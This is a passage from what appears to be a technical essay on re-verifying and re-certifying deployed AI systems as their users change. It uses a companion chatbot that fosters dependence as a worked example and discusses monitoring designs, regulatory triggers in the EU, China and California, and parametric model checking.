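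A simpler option is to monitor only untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can work if the monitor compares patients with the same predicted risk. In addition, either the recorded data must account for every factor that links treatment to outcome, or the bias from unrecorded factors must stay constant so that it cancels out over time. In one simulation where risk rose most among high-risk patients, detection took much longer when clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, because few of the affected patients remained untreated.

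Likewise, if every high-risk user of the assistant gets the safeguard, the developer cannot tell from the other users whether high-risk people have become more vulnerable. The developer could withhold the safeguard from a random tenth of high-risk users, but about 42 more of every 1,000 people in that tenth would become dependent over 30 sessions than if they had it. It might be more acceptable to randomise only borderline cases, although the results might not apply to the users at highest risk.

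### Randomised holdouts

To learn how the assistant as a whole affects people, the developer needs a comparison group without it. A randomised holdout is a group chosen at random to go without a system or feature for a set period. Because people don't choose their group, lonely people, for example, are about equally common in both. Outside drift affects both groups over the same months, so it should largely cancel out.

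*Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (2026) describes a holdout of 10% of about 8.8 million app users that ran for 11 months. The holdout group still received the platform's usual messages, so the comparison measured the effect of the new messaging system, not of messages in general. Comparing two versions of a chatbot has the same limitation. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every experimental group reported growing closer to the chatbot over successive sessions. Subtracting one group's change from another's would remove most of this shared change, even if using the chatbot had caused it.

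A comparison group without AI can show whether the system caused a change. The longitudinal experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 adults to one of three styles of AI or to no AI. The group without AI completed only the first and last surveys, while the other participants also had sessions and weekly questions in between. Some of the difference between them could therefore come from taking part more often. People may also use a chatbot differently if they know researchers are recording them, a problem listed in *Long-term Measurements* (2026).

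People without the assistant cannot be dependent on it, so the developer has to compare the two groups on something else, such as loneliness or time spent with friends. The holdout also has to last long enough for people to change. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) gives the example of a lender that starts rewarding new credit lines, which loan applicants need time to open. A short trial would record only the beginning of their response.

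Randomisation cannot prevent people in the two groups from dropping out at different rates, so the developer should follow everyone, including those who stop using the assistant. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in their Character.AI survey, keeping people who had quit in the main analysis and recording their use as zero. But this does not help when people stop answering questions. Suppose 14% of one group and 26% of the other do not answer. If 4% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents in each group develop a problem, the true rates are 4.8% and 5.6%. The developer, who has data only from respondents, would see 4% in both groups and miss the difference.

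### Staggered rollout

A developer who does not want to withhold the assistant permanently can release it to different groups at different times. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a navigation company that tests a new model in San Francisco before releasing it throughout the Bay Area. If San Franciscans respond differently from other drivers, the test may be misleading. Randomizing the order of release removes this bias.

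Suppose the developer randomly divides a waiting list into an early group, which gets the assistant in January, and a late group, which gets it in July. The table shows invented results.

| Group | Starting date of the 30 sessions | Earlier use | Risk of becoming dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | January | None | 2.96% |
| Late | July | None | 3.54% |
| Early | July | Six months | 5.26% |

Neither group had used the assistant when the group started, so the rise in starting rates from 2.96% to 3.54% suggests 0.58 percentage points of outside drift. In July, both groups live under the same conditions, so the remaining 1.72-point difference between them suggests an effect of six months' use. A human model updated with data from new users alone would meet the 5% limit even though long-term users exceeded it.

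Spillover between users can distort both figures. People in the late group may have heard about the assistant from friends or become attached to a rival app while they waited. The 0.58 points would then include changes that the assistant caused indirectly. The developer can reduce spillover by randomising whole schools or towns, but the trial then needs more people because those in the same place tend to resemble each other. With 50 users per school and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, it needs about twice as many.

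The comparison with unexposed people also ends once the late group starts using the assistant. A developer who waits until after full release to look for induced drift may have no unexposed people left to compare with users.

### New and long-term users

If the developer did not randomise the launch, the simplest substitute is to compare new and long-term users on the same date. This cancels out outside changes that affect both groups equally, but people who joined early may have differed from later users from the start. Some early users have also since left, and those who remain may not be typical of early users.

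Selection can even hide a real increase in risk. In the earlier example, 80% of users have a 0.05% chance per session of becoming dependent and 20% have a 0.3% chance. After 180 sessions, many high-risk users have already become dependent, so their share of the users who are not dependent falls from 20% to 13.7%. Even if no one's risk per session has changed, the average risk over the next 30 sessions falls from 2.92% to 2.47%. If every remaining user's chance per session had risen by 19%, long-term and new users would appear equally vulnerable.

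This selection also affects the early group in the staggered rollout, where only people who are not yet dependent can become dependent after July. The 1.72 points may therefore understate how much six months of use changed those who remained. Measuring the same people repeatedly, for example with an attachment score, avoids mistaking a change in who remains for a change in the individuals. The developer still needs the late group because repeated measurements do not remove outside drift.

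Comparing heavy with light users doesn't isolate the system's effect, because people choose how much they use it. The same self-selection arose in a 28-day ChatGPT trial. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites an updated report on that trial, which linked worse outcomes to heavier voluntary use but found no significant effects of the randomly assigned conditions.

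The developer can also ask randomly chosen existing users to stop using the system. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the shorter one. The reduction was greater for people with older accounts, but was unrelated to their usual daily time with AI. This is consistent with an effect that builds up over months. However, the researchers did not randomise account age, so long-term users may have differed from newer ones from the start.

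Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users. Among those asked to stop using AI for two weeks, 14% missed the final survey, compared with 26% of the others. Zhao and colleagues report that adjusting for this difference gave similar estimates.

A withdrawal experiment measures only effects that change when use stops. If nothing changes, the assistant either had no effect or had a lasting one. Testing people both with and without AI helps separate temporary from lasting effects. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 105 participants took part in three sessions over four weeks. They judged news items alone, then with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. A developer could measure users' loneliness or decisions during normal use and again after a break.

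### The ethics of randomising users

These experiments require the developer to expose some people to a possible harm or withhold a possible benefit from others. The checkerboard test requires deliberately wrong predictions, and Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that another method is needed where this would be unethical. Zhao and colleagues obtained informed consent, but people in routine product tests may not know they are taking part.

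Randomly assigning users to a lower-risk version, such as one with fewer reminders, is easier to justify than assigning them to a more habit-forming one. A staggered rollout is also easier to defend if the developer could not have served everyone at once. Suddenly withdrawing the system is riskier because it could distress the most attached users. The developer could instead encourage a random selection of users to take a break and let them decide. Feng and colleagues suggest encouragement designs of this kind for future research on monitoring. These designs don't force anyone to stop, but they measure the effect only on people who respond to the encouragement, and the most dependent users may not.

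### Both kinds of drift at once

The mixture formula of Lee and Zrnic also applies to the share of users who are dependent. Under system setting θ, that share at time t is

pₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)q(θ) + αₜrₜ

where q(θ) is the share in the part of the population that responds to the system, rₜ is the share in the outside part and αₜ is the outside part's weight. Data from a single version of the assistant reveal only pₜ, and many combinations of the other quantities could produce the same value.

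Lee and Zrnic analyse an algorithm that tries two slightly different settings at the same time and moves towards the better one. In practice, they suggest, a developer could split the population in half. Such a split also helps identify the cause of drift. If one half uses a warm version w and the other a cool version c, the outside term cancels when we subtract:

pₜ(w) − pₜ(c) = (1 − αₜ)[q(w) − q(c)]

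Suppose αₜ is 0.4, and that in the responsive part of the population, 7% of users are dependent with the warm version and 4% with the cool one. If rₜ rises from 2% to 5%, dependence rises from 5.0% to 6.2% in the warm half and from 3.2% to 4.4% in the cool half. The gap between the halves stays at 1.8 points, which is the effect of warmth. The rise of 1.2 points in both halves comes from outside the system.

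With real data, the developer could not be sure of the second conclusion, because both versions might have changed their users equally, for example through a shared memory feature. A randomly chosen late group would help check this, because its members would not yet have used either version.

In the original theory of performative prediction, a developer who repeatedly retrains the system can approach a setting that remains the best one for the population it produces. When outside conditions keep changing, that setting moves. Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining can stay close to it if the induced response is weak enough and the setting moves slowly. A larger outside share allows a stronger induced response. At a constant αₜ of 0.5, for instance, the response can be twice as strong as in a population that responds entirely to the system.

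In a simulation based on credit data, Lee and Zrnic found that a larger outside share improved the results of retraining when the outside part stayed fixed, but worsened them when it changed at random in every round.

The formula leaves out interactions between the two causes, which are harder to identify. If layoffs make the warm version more habit-forming, the gap between the halves will widen, but it could also widen because the effect of warmth builds up with use. Randomly assigning one of the two versions to people who start using the assistant after the layoffs would help separate these explanations. If the gap among these newcomers is wider than it was among the first users after the same amount of use, accumulated use cannot be the reason.

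## What should trigger a new certification

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that obliges the developer to check the guarantee again. After this re-verification, a responsible body re-certifies the system by deciding whether to accept, restrict or withdraw it. Many existing rules use changes to the system as triggers. The companion assistant is a hard case for these rules because its software stays the same while its users become more prone to dependence.

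Experts have not agreed on a list of triggers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with over 250 participants. It lists as open questions what should trigger a re-evaluation, how often to monitor, and whether the timing should depend on dates or events. It also reports too little research on feedback loops between people and AI. One participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning the ways users change their behaviour because they use a system. The report identifies these gaps but does not measure them. Much of its material on feedback loops concerns customer feedback and comparisons of tests before and after release, rather than how a product changes its users.

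### Dates and amounts of use

A fixed date is the simplest trigger. It needs no data about users, and it catches outside drift as well as induced drift. The right date depends on the validity window, which was 13.8 weeks in the companion example. In that example, a daily user's risk of becoming dependent over 30 sessions would have reached 10.3%, about twice the limit, by the time of an annual check. If re-verification takes a month, it has to begin by about week 9.

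A trigger based on exposure fits induced drift better. In the example, 96 sessions use up the margin and re-verification takes a month, so for someone with one session a day, re-verification should begin after about 66 sessions. Someone with five sessions a day would reach 96 before re-verification could finish, even if it began at launch. The developer would have to limit that person's use or verify the assistant for higher exposure before releasing it.

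The developer also has to decide whether to average sessions across users or count them for each user. Suppose 80% of users have had 20 sessions and the other 20% have had 300. The average is 76, so a trigger set at an average of 96 would not fire, even though a fifth of users are far past that number. To avoid this, the certificate could cover each user for only their first 96 sessions, after which the assistant would switch to a more cautious version that the developer had verified for long-term users. A session count would still miss changes in users that come from outside the system.

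### Alarms from a monitor

A monitor's alarm depends on how users actually respond, so it can catch drift that is faster than the developer assumed. Its main weakness is delay. In the example, the developer must wait for 30-session outcomes and then spend a month on re-verification, all before the guarantee fails in week 14.2. This requires detecting the drift as it stood in about week 5.6, when the risk was only 3.8%.

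The betting test described earlier needs about 2,650 users who have completed 30 sessions to distinguish 3.8% from the verified 2.96%, so a service with a few hundred users can't rely on this trigger alone. A larger service still has to choose what level should trigger action. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted "deviation thresholds" that would prompt a review, but Rao and colleagues list how to set baselines and thresholds among the unsolved problems. They also report a warning that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, which would bias a monitor that depends on those surveys.

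### Incidents

An incident, such as a psychiatric emergency after weeks of heavy use, can reveal a harm that nobody included in the human model, but it is much weaker evidence about how often a harm occurs. The companion guarantee allows up to 5% of users to become dependent within 30 sessions, so a single case does not show that the guarantee has failed. A single case can still refute the human model if the model treated it as impossible. For instance, one confirmed relapse would refute a model in which recovered users never become dependent again.

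The rate of dependence could also double without any event that someone would report. Rao and colleagues cite a paper on how incident systems can capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them. Workshop participants added that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. An incident-based trigger would probably respond to rare, dramatic harms and miss a gradual increase in dependence.

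### Changes to the system and growth into new groups

Developers need a trigger based on changes to the system, because a new voice or memory feature can alter how quickly users drift, and the old drift rate may then no longer apply. Relying on this trigger alone is dangerous, because it never fires while the system stays fixed, even if its users change.

Growth into new user groups directly changes the modelled population. One NIST participant pointed out that the stakes depend on who uses a system, for example whether they are children or doctors. Using this growth as a trigger catches the arrival of people the human model doesn't describe, but it misses changes in existing users.

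Growth can even hide those changes. In the staggered rollout described earlier, long-term users had a 5.26% risk and newcomers 3.54%. If the two groups are equal in size, the average risk is 4.40%, which meets a 5% limit on average risk even though long-term users exceed 5%. A rule that requires a new assessment when user numbers double would prompt one at a useful time, but an assessor who looked only at the average might conclude that nothing was wrong.

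The mix of users can also become riskier while the service shrinks, for example if low-risk users get bored and leave. A trigger should therefore use each group's share of users as well as the total number of users.

### The EU Code of Practice

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025). Developers of the most capable models can sign the Code and use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Dependence is not among the four, but they must consider risks to public mental health when they look for other risks.

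Before release, a signatory explains in a Model Report why the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires the report to include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, so the signatory would in effect write its own triggers for a new certification. For the companion assistant, one such condition might be that a user's chance of becoming dependent exceeds 0.15% per session.

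Measure 7.6 requires an updated report, based on a full new risk assessment, if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The examples include the following:

- one of the conditions listed under Measure 7.2 has occurred;
- the model's use has changed materially;
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred;
- new developments have materially undermined the external validity of the evaluations, meaning how well test results predict behaviour outside the test.

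Changes in users could meet several of these descriptions. For example, a manipulation test on people who have never used an AI companion may not predict how people respond after a year with one. The Code therefore covers a fixed model with changing users, provided the signatory finds out about the change.

The monitoring rules do not ensure that signatories measure a model's effects on users. Measure 3.5 requires them to gather information about a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and a signatory could argue that the "and/or" makes measuring effects optional. The suggested methods include user feedback and support for outside research, but signatories only have to take the list into account.

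The Code also requires an updated report every six months for a signatory's most capable models. It exempts models that a more capable one will replace on the market within a month, and models that count as similarly safe to or safer than one already assessed. It also exempts models whose capabilities, propensities and affordances are unchanged, so a change in users alone does not force the update. Even without that last exemption, six months would be too long for the companion assistant, whose 30-session risk would have reached 6.7% by then.

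The exemption still applies if the same number of people use the model and become more dependent on it. Rapid growth in users arguably removes the exemption, because an appendix lists the number of end-users under the heading "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources". But user numbers may be one of the "other" sources rather than an affordance.

Samwald and colleagues did include a check without this exemption. Signatories must assess their general risk procedures at least every 12 months, taking into account how people use their models. This assessment could reveal that a company has no way to notice drift, but it doesn't require the company to recalculate the risk of any particular model.

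The deadlines also differ. A signatory that deliberately changes a model must complete the new assessment before releasing the change. If the users change, it should complete the update within a reasonable time after becoming aware of the grounds for it. Some difference is unavoidable, because a developer can delay a release but can't stop its users from changing. Until the update is complete, the system may keep running on an expired guarantee, unless the signatory left enough margin. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for changes in the sources of risk after the assessment.

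### The AI Act

The AI Act's rules on repeated assessment apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products. A text-based companion would normally fall outside these categories, although one that infers emotions from a user's voice might qualify as high-risk. The rules are still the most detailed European model for re-certifying AI, so they are worth applying to the companion assistant as a hypothetical case.

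Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as "a change to an AI system" that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition doesn't cover users growing more attached to an unchanged assistant, because the system itself hasn't changed. If they start to use it as a therapist, its intended purpose stays the same as long as the provider doesn't promote that use.

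Some changes in the system's behaviour do not count either. Article 43(4) exempts changes in a system that continues to learn if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. Under this rule, an assistant that learns over months what keeps each user talking might need no new assessment if the provider had planned for and documented that kind of learning.

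Under Article 44, certificates expire after at most four years for the uses listed in Annex III and five years for the products covered by Annex I, and extending one requires a reassessment. If drift in the companion example continued at the same pace for four years, the 30-session risk would reach 29%. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, so they have no certificate from an outside body that could expire. An outside body that has issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it early if it finds that the system no longer complies.

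Article 72 offers a better route. It requires providers to collect data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and use them to evaluate whether the system still complies. Article 9 also requires them to consider new risks that these data reveal. A provider that discovers users are becoming more dependent on the system might have to correct it, and if the correction is a substantial modification, Article 43(4) requires a new assessment. The change in users then leads to re-certification only because the provider changed the system in response.

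These provisions have little practical force yet. Under the July 2026 amendment to the Act (official text on EUR-Lex), the main high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans. It could use that guidance to ask providers to track changes in users, which Article 72 doesn't explicitly mention.

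The amended Article 111 creates a larger gap. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. If a company launches an Annex III system in November 2027 and never redesigns it, the high-risk rules will not apply to it, however much its users change. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. The ban on harmful manipulation applies to all AI systems regardless of launch date, but it sets no schedule for checking their effects.

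One new provision uses a broader trigger. The AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the European Commission, can close an investigation by making a company's promises legally binding. It may, but need not, reopen the case after a material change in any fact on which it based the decision. A change in users could count as such a change. The provision helps only after an investigation has begun, and it applies mainly to systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and to systems on very large online platforms.

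### Companion chatbots in China and California

Chinese rules specific to AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. They prohibit providers from inducing emotional dependency or addiction and from undermining users' real-world relationships, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). These prohibitions resemble an effect-based specification, but they include no numerical limit or method of measurement.

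The rules also require repeated safety assessments. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the main occasions:

- before a provider launches a companion service or adds companion features to an existing one;
- when new technology significantly changes the service;
- when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
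- when there are security risks that may affect national security or the public interest.

The user thresholds can require a new assessment even if the software hasn't changed, so they are the closest existing rule to a trigger for a changing population. But they measure the number of users, not users' exposure or dependence. An app with 90,000 loyal monthly users and few new registrations could run for years without reaching either threshold. An app that has already passed both has no higher threshold to trigger another assessment.

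The assessment must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service, so an assessor could notice that exposure is rising. Provincial authorities also review the reports every year. They could find that an old report's figures are out of date, but reviewing a report does not produce new measurements of users.

The rules come closer to monitoring dependence when they deal with individual users. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must remind her that the content comes from AI and display a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use. To comply, the provider needs some way to recognise these signs. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* discusses a December 2025 draft that explicitly required providers to be able to identify users' states. Neither duty requires providers to measure how common dependence is.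 A provider could send reminders to twice as many users as the year before without having to reassess the service.

Even so, these reminders could supply data for a trigger. For example, a regulator could require a new assessment if the share of users who receive them rises by half. Providers would then have a reason to recognise fewer signs of dependence, so the regulator would also need an independent survey. The fines give providers little incentive to be accurate, since the highest fine Latham & Watkins report is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also suspend a service.

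California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours during continued use, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The law does not require them to measure users' dependence on the chatbot or repeat a safety assessment. A rise in referrals might mean that users have changed, but it could also come from having more users or better detection of suicidal messages.

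### Safety performance indicators

The rules above mostly list general events. Triggers can also be derived from the system's safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. In many industries, companies write the safety case before release and seldom revise it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024) proposes a partly automated way to keep it up to date, using methods used for self-driving cars.

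A safety performance indicator links a claim in the safety case to a measurement and a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the evidence no longer supports the claim, and the developer has to re-examine the claim and every conclusion that depends on it. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, recommends such indicators.

The guarantee for the companion assistant could rest on the claims in this table.

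| Claim about users | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A new user's chance of becoming dependent is at most 0.1% per session | Dependence among people in their first 30 sessions | Evidence of a risk above 2.96% |
| The chance rises by at most 0.00005 per week of daily use | Difference between new and long-term users, from a randomised rollout | Evidence of a faster rise |
| At most 20% of users are in the high-risk group | Results of a survey of randomly chosen users | Evidence of a share above 20% |

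An alarm about the overall rate of dependence shows only that the guarantee is in danger. These indicators can also show which assumption has failed, and therefore which part of the human model the developer has to replace. They work even when the system doesn't change, because the claims are about its users. But the 2024 paper demonstrated its approach on offensive cyber capabilities, where the main concern is what a model can do rather than how it changes people.

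An indicator can only monitor a claim that someone has written down. If the safety case rests on an unstated assumption that users have no other AI companion, nobody will measure whether they do. The paper acknowledges that getting the initial argument right still matters most, particularly for severe risks.

The NIST report adds two objections to monitoring by metrics in general. Workshop participants cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, as when a developer trains an assistant on a monitor's signal. They also cited the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to find. A companion developer can log minutes of use automatically but has to interview people about failed attempts to cut down, so the indicators may end up tracking only minutes. These objections do not rule out safety performance indicators, but they are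 a reason to include some that take more work to measure.

### Combining the triggers

Since every trigger misses some kinds of drift, the developer needs several and should act on whichever fires first. Time and exposure can be combined into one trigger that adds up each user's drift from outside causes and from use. At the rates in the earlier example, re-verification should begin when any user's total is a month from the largest drift the margin tolerates. This happens in week 7 for someone who has one session a day and in week 36 for someone who has one a week.

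The other settings could be as follows:

- **Monitor:** an alarm from a test designed to detect a 30-session risk of 3.8%.
- **Incident:** any confirmed case of a kind that the human model treats as impossible.
- **System:** any change to the assistant's memory, reminders or tone.
- **User groups:** a rise of 15 percentage points in the high-risk group's share, which would bring the average risk to about 4%, or the arrival of a group that the model leaves out.

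Many triggers will sometimes fire when the guarantee still holds. If each one required a full re-certification, developers would have a strong reason to set triggers that fire too rarely. The Code of Practice reduces the work by using two stages. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they define in advance, such as ones based on time or user access, and carry out a broader or full assessment if the results call for it. For the companion assistant, the lighter test could be a survey of a few hundred randomly chosen long-term users. This survey could miss a small rise in risk, so a result close to the limit should also lead to a full re-verification.

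The developer would still choose most of these conditions for its own product. Participants in the NIST workshops described competitive pressure to move fast and weak incentives to report problems. A certifying body could counter this by requiring its approval for the triggers before launch and for any later change to them. It would also need access to the monitoring data, because a developer that doesn't measure dependence won't report that a threshold has been crossed.

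## How re-verification works and when it settles

After a trigger fires, the developer has to recompute the guarantee for the assistant's current users. Software engineers have automated this kind of recomputation for robots and networks of devices, and call it runtime quantitative verification. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) describes a network that tracks radio interference, updates a model of itself, and switches to the configuration that should lose the fewest messages.

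For the companion assistant, the procedure would have four steps:

1. Estimate from recent data the chance p that a user becomes dependent in a session, with a range of uncertainty.
2. Put that range into a formula computed before launch, here 1 − (1 − p)³⁰.
3. Compare the result with the 5% limit.
4. If the result is too high, find a setting of the assistant that passes and switch to it.

### Estimating the chance from live data

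Suppose the developer follows 10,000 recent sessions of users who are not yet dependent, and 18 of these users become dependent. The estimate of p is 0.18%, and the formula gives a risk of 5.3% over 30 sessions. Because 18 is a small number, the 95% confidence interval for p is wide, from 0.107% to 0.284%. The risk could therefore be anywhere from 3.2% to 8.2%, so these data neither confirm nor refute the guarantee.

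A cautious developer would renew the guarantee only if the whole interval met the limit, meaning its upper end was below 0.171%. If the true chance is 0.1%, showing this typically takes about 14,000 sessions, or a week of data from 2,000 daily users. If the true chance is 0.15%, it takes about 150,000 sessions, or almost 11 weeks. At the drift rate in the example, the chance would have passed 0.2% by then. The developer of a service this size therefore can't renew the guarantee when the chance is already close to the limit.

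The developer could add older data to narrow the interval. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, describe the standard way to do this. The developer starts with a prior estimate p₀ and decides how many observations, n₀, it is worth. After k users become dependent in n new sessions, the updated estimate is

(n₀p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

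If the original 0.1% counts as 20,000 sessions, the 18 new cases raise the estimate only to 0.127%, and the computed risk is 3.7%, which passes comfortably. If it counts as 1,000 sessions, the estimate is 0.173% and the risk is 5.05%, which fails. Giving the original figure a large weight n₀ assumes that users have hardly changed, but the developer is re-verifying because they may have, so n₀ should be small after a drift alarm.

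The developer also has to allow for errors in deciding who is dependent. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) treats a similar problem in a robot that helps people with restricted mobility put on a coat. The robot cannot observe directly whether the person is comfortable, so a classifier estimates this. One model computes how often the classifier is right, and a second uses those figures to choose whether to dress the person quickly or slowly. A developer could link a proxy for dependence to the human model in the same way, so that the computed risk reflects the proxy's errors.

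### A formula computed in advance

The companion formula has one unknown, but a realistic human model could have thousands of states. Parametric model checking leaves the uncertain probabilities as symbols and computes the result once, as a formula. *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains* (Gainer, Hahn and Schewe, 2018) does this by removing states one at a time. When the software removes a state, it connects the states before it directly to the states after it and gives each new connection the probability of the path it replaces.

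Suppose a user becomes attached with probability q in a session. In each later session, an attached user becomes dependent with probability a or loses the attachment with probability b. Removing the attached state from the model leaves a direct transition to dependence with probability qa/(a + b). If q is 1%, a is 2% and b is 8%, that probability is 0.2%. The formula does not account for how long the attachment lasts, so checking a limit on dependence within 30 sessions would also require states that count sessions.

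Gainer and colleagues store the formula as a network of additions and multiplications in which repeated parts appear only once. This made the analysis 20 to 120 times faster than when the formula was stored as a fraction of two polynomials. Some of their formulas have millions of parts, but inserting new numbers is still very fast and takes a predictable time. They can also calculate with intervals, so that rounding errors don't make a result look better than it is. Interval arithmetic could also carry the uncertainty about p through to the computed risk. Speed matters little for a companion assistant, though, because gathering the data takes weeks.

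The last step is to adapt the system. In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), the software responds to an unexpected change by verifying configurations with the latest estimates and looking for ones that meet the requirements. The companion assistant's configurations could differ in tone and in the number of reminders. But each configuration has its own p, which can't be calculated from the formula, so the p for a version with a cooler tone is a guess if nobody has tried that version on the current users.

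Weyns and Iftikhar note that the choice of configuration is only as good as the models behind it, and recommend testing or simulation as a further check. They also assume that the environment changes much more slowly than the system adapts, and exclude systems containing entities that pursue their own goals. But users pursue their own goals and may respond to every adaptation.

### Learning from what the developer can observe

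Often nobody has observed the probabilities in the human model, but the developer knows something about their combined effect. Gerasimou and Zhao developed EPIK for this situation. In their example, the operators of a fruit-picking robot know from about 200 missions that 80% succeed and that a mission takes 4.75 seconds on average, but not how often each movement fails. EPIK searches for movement probabilities that reproduce the known figures, then uses them to verify something nobody recorded, such as energy use. It runs before deployment and produces the prior estimates that live data later update.

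For the companion assistant, a survey might show that 3% of users are dependent at any one time. If users can recover and relapse, many combinations of onset and recovery rates fit this figure. For example, users could have a 0.1% chance of becoming dependent per session while 3.2% of dependent users recover per session, or a 0.3% chance while 9.7% recover. The risk of becoming dependent within 30 sessions is 2.96% in the first case and 8.6% in the second, so the developer cannot tell from the survey alone whether the guarantee holds. The developer would also have to measure how long dependence usually lasts.

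### When the model has the wrong structure

New parameter values help only if the model of the users has the right states and connections. Suppose users become dependent in two stages. In each session, 2% of unattached users become attached, and 1% of attached users become dependent. The developer's model has no attached state, only a constant chance p that a user becomes dependent in each session.

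After ten sessions, 0.83% of users are dependent. From this, the developer estimates a constant probability p of 0.083% per session and computes a 30-session risk of 2.5%. The true risk is 6.6%, because few users are attached at first and their number grows. Following more people through ten sessions would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. One warning sign is that the estimate of p depends on when the developer measures it, since the same users would yield 0.36% between the 20th and 30th sessions.

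The remedy is to add the missing state, measure attachment, and compute a new formula. *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains* (Gainer, Hahn and Schewe, 2018) shows how to avoid repeating all the work. The method first removes the states that are unlikely to change and saves the intermediate results. If the structure changes elsewhere, only the later steps need repeating. One example is a protocol in which a device tests whether a network address is free. Allowing one more test adds a single state, so the software can reuse almost all the earlier work.

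To benefit from this, the developer has to predict which parts of the model might change. Attachment and relapse are obvious candidates, but a response nobody has thought of may require a new analysis. The methods also don't discover the missing state, so in the example someone would have to notice that p keeps rising with exposure and work out why.

### Does repeated re-verification end?

If the developer changes the assistant after a failed check, the new version may change its users again, which could make another check fail. The closest theory concerns retraining. Perdomo and colleagues studied a developer who repeatedly deploys a model, observes the resulting population D(θ), and fits the next model to it. A stable point of this process is a model that retraining returns unchanged. Their theorem depends on three quantities:

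- **Sensitivity (σ)** limits how strongly the population responds. If the model's parameters change by some distance, the population changes by at most σ times that distance. The change in the population is the smallest average amount by which people's data would have to move to turn the old population into the new one.
- **Strong convexity (γ)** is the least curvature of the loss, the function that scores the model's errors. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of its lowest point.
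- **Smoothness (β)** is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

If σ is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most σβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its initial value. Retraining converges because, when the loss is steeply curved, a modest change in the population moves the best parameters only slightly. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing.

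This applies to re-verification only by analogy. Retraining minimizes average loss, while in re-verification the developer looks for a setting that keeps harm below a limit, so there is no loss whose curvature the developer could measure. The reasoning about feedback still applies, though, so re-verification settles if each change to the setting leads to a smaller change at the next check.

Let θ be the assistant's warmth, from 0 for a neutral tone without reminders to 1 for the warmest version. Suppose that a warmer assistant makes its users more prone to dependence, so the next check permits less warmth. If the developer always adopts the warmest setting that passes, then

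θ_next = max(0, 1 − sθ)

where s is the strength of the users' response. The table starts from the warmest version.

| Check | s = 0.5 | s = 1.5 | s = 1.5, moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.406 |
| 4 | 0.688 | 1 | 0.398 |
| Long run | 0.67 | Alternates between 0 and 1 | 0.4 |

When s is 1.5, the developer switches forever between the coldest and the warmest version, even though 0.4 is a stable point (1 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.4). The developer can reach 0.4 by moving only halfway towards the permitted setting each time. In this example, halfway steps work for any s below 3, and a stronger response requires smaller steps. This is not a general rule for retraining. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem for small update steps requires a weaker response than their theorem for full retraining.

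### Settling safely

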